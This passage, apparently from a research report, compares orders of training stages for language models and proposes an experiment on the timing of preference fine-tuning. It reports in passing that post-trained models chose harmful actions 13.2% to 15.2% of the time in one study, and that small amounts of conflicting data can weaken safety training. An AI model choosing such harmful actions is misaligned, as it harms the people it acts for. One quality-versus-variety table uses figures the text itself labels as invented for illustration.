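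The copy with the generous early limit learned to explore too much. It kept starting new attempts without developing them far enough. This did little harm on easy games but hurt performance on hard ones, where a complete attempt takes five equations. It did worse than the other copy on the hard games and improved more slowly, even with further training. Setlur and colleagues suggest that long, wandering answers make it harder to identify during training which steps helped, but they didn't test this explanation thoroughly.

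A length limit that is too short can also be harmful. When the researchers trained a model on hard math problems with a short limit, it learned to stop early and commit to an answer. To avoid this, they increase difficulty and length together. At each stage, they choose the shortest limit at which doubling the length would improve the score by no more than about 20%.

They used this approach to train Qwen3 1.7B on easy math problems with a limit of 8,000 tokens, then on harder ones with 16,000. Its first-try score on the 2025 AIME rose from 35.5% to 43.8%, and its score within 32 tries rose from 65.2% to 67.2%. This is another case where RLVR improved a model's reliability without reducing the number of problems it could solve, at least within 32 tries.

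The curriculum mattered most for problems unlike those in training. On a familiar mix of easy, medium and hard problems, the model trained on that mix scored 58.9%, compared with 54.3% for the model trained only on easy problems. But the easy-only model did better on the 2025 AIME when both models could write longer answers.

In *Exploration by Exploitation*, Lee, Ke and other collaborators of Gopnik (2025) describe CURATE, a curriculum that adjusts task difficulty to an agent's current competence. An agent that starts with a very hard task may never earn a reward, so random exploration teaches it nothing. Skills learned on easier tasks bring it close enough to success for exploration to be useful. Exploitation thus prepares the agent to explore, and the two alternate instead of forming a single early stage and a single late one.

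*Evolutionary Discovery of Developmental Reward Schedules in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Nadelsticher Ruvalcaba, 2026) used evolutionary algorithms to schedule rewards for agents in two simple grid worlds. Besides the main reward for finishing, agents earned small rewards for causing a change, visiting new places and getting close to the goal. The algorithms could change the weight of each small reward during training. Human development suggested rewarding changes first, then novelty, then closeness to the goal, but in both worlds the evolved schedules gave novelty the most weight early on.

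This partly supports exploring early, but performance was mixed. In the first world, the best evolved schedule scored 0.744 on average, compared with 0.668 for the main reward alone. In the second, the best scored 0.902 against 0.871, but two of the four algorithms produced schedules that averaged only 0.266. The search in the second world also stopped improving within its first, randomly chosen group of schedules, so evolution contributed little. These agents learned from scratch in tiny worlds, so their results are a poor guide to training a language model that already knows a great deal.

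### Separate specialists

A developer who keeps the base model can train several copies of it for different purposes, such as giving reliable advice and generating varied ideas. This is more like the division between scout and worker honeybees than like childhood. The developer can keep the copies separate and send each request to the most suitable one, merge their weights, or train a single model on all their answers, which is a form of distillation.

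Keeping the copies separate preserves their differences but costs more to run and requires a good way to choose between them. Merging and distillation produce a single model, which may not keep the variety of its sources. Distillation is SFT on model-written answers, so it can copy a teacher's phrasing as well as its skills. Using several different teachers might reduce this problem, and the developer could check by comparing the merged model's variety with the specialists' combined variety.

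Baines and colleagues tested a simple form of merging. They trained a base version of Gemma 4 on the charter documents, then added the resulting weight changes to the public instruction-tuned version. After supervised fine-tuning (SFT) on the ambiguous examples, the merged model followed the charter 34 points more often than a control. With reinforcement learning instead of SFT, and no written reasoning, the difference was only 8 points. Weight changes can therefore transfer a tendency from one model to another, but later training can greatly weaken it. The experiment didn't test whether merging preserves variety.

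### A repair stage at the end

The last option is to accept some narrowing during training and repair the finished model. This option has the best direct evidence that it fixes specific faults. Further fine-tuning restored variety on survey questions and steerability on value questions, and Xie and colleagues used it to restore calibration.

A repair stage takes less compute than repeating all the earlier training, but it fixes only what the developer has measured and has data for. After repair, a model may give varied answers to survey questions but still suggest the same few research ideas. The repair can also undo earlier training. A little conflicting data can reverse a preference, so even a small repair set could accidentally weaken safety training.

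### Choosing an order

The right order depends on what the developer wants to protect. Experiments with preference signals or preference-tuned models support only some of these options.

| Purpose | Option | Evidence with preference training | Evidence from RLVR or other training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leave room for later learning | Short, broad SFT, then preference fine-tuning late | **Inferred:** DPO narrows models, but no direct test of its timing | Heavy SFT often reduces later gains, with exceptions |
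| Make unwanted text rare from the start | Preference or safety signals in pretraining | **Shown** in small models; effects can survive SFT and DPO | A little conflicting SFT can reverse the effect |
| Solve hard problems that a program can check | Pass@k reward, then ordinary reward | **Inferred:** no test with preference scores | **Shown** for RLVR, with a large gain at 7B and a small one at 32B |
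| Serve users who need different amounts of variety | Separate specialists | **Inferred:** tuned models differ in the answers they cover | Little evidence on whether merging keeps variety |
| Correct a known fault in a finished model | Repair stage | **Shown** for survey variety in instruction-tuned models | **Shown** for calibration after reinforcement learning |

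## Designing an experiment that measures the tradeoff

A university group could test whether the timing of preference fine-tuning matters by training copies of one open model on the same material in different orders. The group would then measure how varied each copy's answers are and how well it learns something new.

### What the closest experiments left out

In *Understanding the Synergy between SFT, RLVR, and OPD in LLM Post-Training*, Acikgoz, Li and colleagues (2026) prepared copies of a 4-billion-parameter Qwen base model for RLVR in two ways. They trained some copies to imitate a larger model's solutions and others by on-policy distillation, in which the copy writes its own solutions and the larger model grades each token. The two groups began RLVR with similar accuracy and overlapping entropy, but after 260 steps the copies trained by on-policy distillation scored 38.5% to 43.1%,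 while those trained by imitation scored 33.4% to 36.8%. The experiment did not vary preference fine-tuning.

Aphale and Liu (2026), in *SFT Overtraining Predicts Rank Inversion via Entropy Collapse Under RLVR*, come closer to linking a model's present breadth to its later learning. They gave a 3-billion-parameter Qwen coding model between 1 and 5.8 passes of SFT, then the same RLVR. The extra SFT raised first-try accuracy from 15% to 19% but roughly halved entropy, and the best pass@10 score during RLVR fell from 81% to 48%. The size of this effect is uncertain, because the gap shrank to 60% versus 55% when they drew 128 answers per problem after RLVR instead of 20, and a DeepSeek model showed no such decline. They also varied the amount of SFT, not preference fine-tuning, and tested on only 40 problems.

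The most direct evidence counts against the idea that preference fine-tuning harms later learning. *Olmo 3* reports running 1,000 steps of RLVR from both the SFT and the DPO checkpoints of the 7-billion-parameter model. The SFT version caught up on some tasks but never overtook the DPO version. However, the two versions trained on differently filtered data, and the comparison didn't include learning an unfamiliar task.

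Other experiments cover parts of the question. Karouzos and colleagues' summarization experiment measured quality and variety but didn't vary the timing or test later learning. Sam and colleagues varied when safety material entered pretraining. *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (Minder, Moskvoretskii and colleagues, 2026) did the same with short reflections on values, using identical material in the early and late versions. Both studies tested safety and general ability, but not variety or the learning of new tasks.

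### Eight training plans

The full study could use OLMo 2 1B, which is small enough to train many times. *Answering in the User's Variety* (2026) lists public checkpoints for each stage of OLMo 2 at 1, 7, 13 and 32 billion parameters, so the group can compare the copies it trains with the developer's. The group could then repeat the most informative plans on Olmo 3 7B, whose developers released the training data and code. *WildTrace* (2026) describes running DPO on that model with eight GPUs.

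Every copy starts from the same base model and gets the same short warm-up in answering questions. It then goes through SFT, RLVR and DPO, and the plans differ in when DPO comes. The preference pairs are the same in every plan.

| Timing | Training after the warm-up |
|---|---|
| Early | DPO, then SFT, then RLVR |
| Late | SFT, then RLVR, then DPO |
| Gradual | SFT, then RLVR, in four parts, with 10%, 20%, 30% and 40% of the preference pairs after successive parts |
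| Never | SFT, then RLVR, with extra SFT instead of DPO |

The group runs each schedule with both narrow and broad SFT data, which makes eight plans. One model writes every answer in the narrow set, while a dozen models and some people answer the same prompts for the broad set. The answers in the two sets should match in length and average quality, so that only their variety differs.

The "never" copies are trained with SFT on the chosen answers from the preference pairs, but not on the comparisons. To match DPO's compute, they need more SFT examples than there are pairs. Training on an answer takes about three times as much compute as running the model over it once. DPO trains on two answers and also runs the reference model over both, so a pair takes as much compute as about eight runs, compared with three for an SFT example.

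Crossing timing with SFT breadth makes every run count toward both questions. The design also shows whether broad SFT protects a model from early preference fine-tuning:

$$\text{protection} = (\text{late} - \text{early})_{\text{narrow}} - (\text{late} - \text{early})_{\text{broad}}$$

Measuring this as precisely as the average effect of timing takes four times as many runs, so a small study would detect only a large protective effect.

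All other settings should stay fixed, including weight decay, which keeps a model's weights small. *Weight Decay Improves Language Model Plasticity* (Han, Bordt and colleagues, 2026) found that weight decay changes how well a base model learns later. Some base models in the study scored worse than others after pretraining but better after further training.

### Breadth now, and its price

At the end of each stage, the group saves a checkpoint and samples 16 answers from it for each prompt. It measures variety among the usable answers, calibration, and how well the model can be steered toward each side of a disagreement. It also records how far each copy has moved from the base model, because *Learning, Fast and Slow* (2026) links greater distance to weaker learning of later tasks.

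Increasing breadth may also make a model give more harmful answers or follow instructions less well. The group should measure both again after the copies have learned new tasks. Sam and colleagues measured safety again after fine-tuning their models on ordinary math problems, since even harmless training data can weaken refusals.

### Later competence

*Prior Action Control Causally Alters Language-Model Plasticity* (Schulz, 2026) provides a good template for measuring later learning. Pairs of identical copies of a small Qwen model played a simple game. Both copies in each pair received the same rewards, but only one copy's rewards depended on its own answers. Schulz then kept only the weights, gave each copy a fresh optimizer (which tracks past updates), and trained both on a new task.

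The copies whose rewards had depended on their answers gained 4.0 points more over their starting scores than the copies they were paired with, and did better in all eight pairs. On two of the four things they had to learn, they started behind but took the lead within four updates, so choosing a model by its starting score would have meant choosing the slower learner.

In the proposed study, the new tasks should be ones that no training text could contain, such as programming in an invented language or playing an invented game. Each copy learns from 16, 64, 256 or 1,024 examples, and the main result is how many examples it needs to reach 70% accuracy. If it scores 60% after 256 examples and 80% after 1,024, it needs about 512, the midpoint on a logarithmic scale. The group should choose the learning rate for each plan on a separate practice task, so that the effect of a badly chosen rate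 isn't mistaken for poor learning ability.

Each copy's gain over its own starting score is also worth reporting, but this measure favors copies with more room to improve. That may partly explain why Acikgoz and colleagues found that small base models gained about 19 points from distillation, while instruction-tuned versions gained less than 3.

Each task should come in two forms, one with example answers and one with only a reward for being right. A narrow range of answers should hurt the model more in the second form, where it has to find a correct answer by itself. Learning from rewards can also stall when the model rarely succeeds. Aphale and Liu calculate that when the success rate is below 8.3%, more than half of all groups of eight answers earn identical rewards, so the model learns nothing from them.

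The group can test unusual methods by adding one to the warm-up examples. During the warm-up, every copy except a few controls learns two ways to solve an invented family of puzzles, with the rarer way appearing in 5% of the examples. The controls never see the rarer way. The later test uses only puzzles that the common way can't solve and is scored by pass@16.

### What each hypothesis predicts

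Preference fine-tuning might remove only bad answers, suppress good answers that the model can still recover, or destroy breadth that the model needs for later learning. The table shows what each hypothesis predicts for the preference-tuned copies compared with the "never" copies.

| Measure | Only bad answers removed | Suppressed but recoverable | Lost, and later learning suffers |
|---|---|---|---|
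| Variety of all answers | Lower | Lower | Lower |
| Variety of good answers, at equal quality | Same | Lower | Lower |
| Steerability | Same | Lower until repaired | Lower even after repair |
| Puzzles that need the rare method | Same or better | Worse until repaired | Worse even after repair |
| Examples needed to learn new tasks | Same or fewer | About the same | More |

All three hypotheses predict the first row, that answers become less varied, so we can't use this common finding to choose between them. Measuring variety among good answers distinguishes the first hypothesis from the other two, and measuring repair and later learning distinguishes the second from the third.

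The group can try several light repairs. The cheapest is a higher temperature, but a failure there proves little. In *Don't Mask the Environment* (2026), raising one agent's temperature until its entropy matched another's left the gap in pass@16 intact. A stronger test is to average the tuned model's weights with the base model's:

$$\theta_{\text{blend}} = \alpha\,\theta_{\text{tuned}} + (1-\alpha)\,\theta_{\text{base}}$$

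*When RL Fails after SFT* reports that blending with α set to 0.5 restored most of the entropy of an overtrained SFT model while keeping much of its skill. Blending and then resetting some neurons made reinforcement learning effective again. Blending also undoes some of the preference fine-tuning, so the group should compare copies at equal quality.

Another option is a short round of training, like the one Dierking and colleagues used to restore steerability. Such training might teach a skill afresh instead of recovering it, but comparing the tuned copies with the controls can distinguish the two. Suppose the controls need 500 examples to learn the rare puzzle method. A tuned copy that needs only 50 retained most of what it learned in the warm-up, while one that also needs about 500 had probably lost the method.

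If narrowing limits what a model can discover, the early copies should also gain less from RLVR than the "never" copies. The late copies should do about as well as the "never" copies, since they won't have had any preference fine-tuning by that point. The results may also fit none of the columns. The *Olmo 3* comparison suggests that a preference-tuned model might give less varied answers and still learn at least as well.

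### Why training runs matter more than prompts

Suppose the group wants to detect a 3-point difference in pass@16. For each prompt, it subtracts one model's score from the other's, and these differences have a standard deviation of 0.30. With a 5% significance level and an 80% chance of detecting a real difference, the number of prompts is

$$n = \left(\frac{(1.96 + 0.84) \times 0.30}{0.03}\right)^2 = 784$$

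A 1.5-point difference would take four times as many. Timing effects can be this small. Tice and colleagues' post-trained models chose harmful actions 13.2% of the time when the documents about well-behaved AI appeared throughout pretraining, and 15.2% when the documents appeared only in the last 1%.

However, 784 prompts can only show that two particular models differ. Training again with a new random seed, which changes the order of the examples and other chance events, produces a somewhat different model. If the true gap between two plans varies from seed to seed with a standard deviation of 2 points, the standard error with $s$ seeds per plan is

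$$\text{SE} = \sqrt{\frac{0.30^2}{n} + \frac{0.02^2}{s}}$$

Detecting a 3-point effect requires a standard error of about 1.07 points or less. The 2-point figure is an assumption that the group should replace with an estimate from a pilot.

| Prompts | Seeds per plan | Standard error, in points |
|---|---|---|
| 784 | 1 | 2.3 |
| 7,840 | 1 | 2.0 |
| 784 | 8 | 1.3 |
| 1,600 | 8 | 1.0 |

With one seed, using ten times as many prompts barely helps. Real variation between seeds may be larger than 2 points. In one of Aphale and Liu's settings, the best and worst of three seeds differed by 16 points, though the small test set probably accounts for some of that gap.

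The number of seeds also limits how strong the evidence can be. A sign-flip test calculates how often chance alone would make the pairs agree so well. Schulz's eight pairs all favored the same side, which would happen by chance with probability 2/2⁸, or 0.008. Five pairs that all agreed would give 0.06, so a comparison needs at least six pairs to reach the usual 0.05 threshold. Running eight seeds for each of the eight plans takes 64 training runs, which is the main reason to start with a 1-billion-parameter model.

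Small differences can disappear when the test problems are resampled. In *Stage-1 Controls the Entropy Regime, Not the Outcome* (2026), a 5.2-point lead in pass@16 held up under resampling, but a 2.0-point lead did not. Resampling problems doesn't account for variation between training runs.

### Reading off an exchange rate

To see how much quality it must give up for more breadth, the group plots quality against breadth, with a curve for each plan. It samples each model at several temperatures to get the points on that model's curve. Quality is the share of answers that are acceptable, and breadth is the number of different kinds of answer among eight acceptable ones. The numbers below are invented for illustration.

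| Plan | Temperature | Acceptable answers | Kinds among eight acceptable answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never | 0.7 | 74% | 4.0 |
| Never | 1.0 | 70% | 4.8 |
| Late | 1.0 | 82% | 3.2 |
| Late | 1.3 | 74% | 4.0 |
| Early | 1.0 | 80% | 2.8 |
| Early | 1.3 | 74% | 3.1 |

At temperature 1.0, the late preference fine-tuning model scores 12 points higher on quality than the "never" model but gives 1.6 fewer kinds of answer, a gain of 7.5 points for each kind lost. But at 74% quality the two models are equally varied, so a higher temperature can restore all the variety the late model lost. The early model gives only 3.1 kinds at that quality. It gives fewer kinds than the late model at each temperature, and its quality is also lower except at 1.3, where the two are equal. The late model is therefore a better choice than the early one for anyone who cares only about quality and variety.

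Raising the late model's temperature from 1.0 to 1.3 lowers quality by 8 points and adds 0.8 kinds, a loss of 10 points per added kind. The developer should decide what rate is acceptable for the intended use before seeing the results. The group should also publish the curves, because the ratio becomes unstable when two plans barely differ in breadth.

The same plot works for later competence if we replace the kinds of answer with the number of examples the model needs to learn a new task.

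### How the study could mislead

Test questions may already be in the training data. Karouzos and colleagues found that in six of their 15 benchmarks, including HumanEval and both sets of competition math, 7% to 30% of the material overlapped with Olmo 3's post-training data. A model that has memorized an answer will look narrow and accurate. Newly generated problems avoid this. Novelty matters most for the invented tasks, because a copy already familiar with a task would appear to learn it quickly.

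Equal compute doesn't guarantee equal progress on preferences. DPO may achieve less when it starts from a nearly untrained model, and later SFT may undo part of its effect. The early copies could then stay varied only because they learned fewer preferences. The group should therefore compare the plans both at equal compute and at checkpoints with equal scores on a separate set of preference pairs.

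Judge models may also give higher scores to typical text. If a judge marks down good but unusual answers, a varied model will look worse than it is, and matching models on quality will hide a real loss of variety. Programs can score the puzzles and code without this problem. For other tasks, people should rate a sample that includes plenty of rare answers, because a judge can agree with people overall and still misjudge most of the unusual ones. The judge in Karouzos and colleagues' earlier study agreed with people 62% to 80% of the time, about as often as people agreed with one another, but even that rate would not rule this out.

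An experiment on small models may underestimate or overestimate the effects in large ones. When Minder and colleagues moved from a 1.7-billion-parameter model to a 3-billion-parameter one with five times as much training text, the advantage of starting early grew from about 4 points to 19 on a test of risky choices. A study at the smaller size could easily have missed it. But *Can Scale Save Us From Plasticity Loss in Large Language Models?* predicts that larger models lose their ability to learn later in training than smaller ones do, so a 1-billion-parameter model might show damage that a larger one would avoid. Repeating the early, late and "never" plans at 7 billion parameters would show whether the effects grow or shrink with size, although that model is still far smaller than the leading ones.
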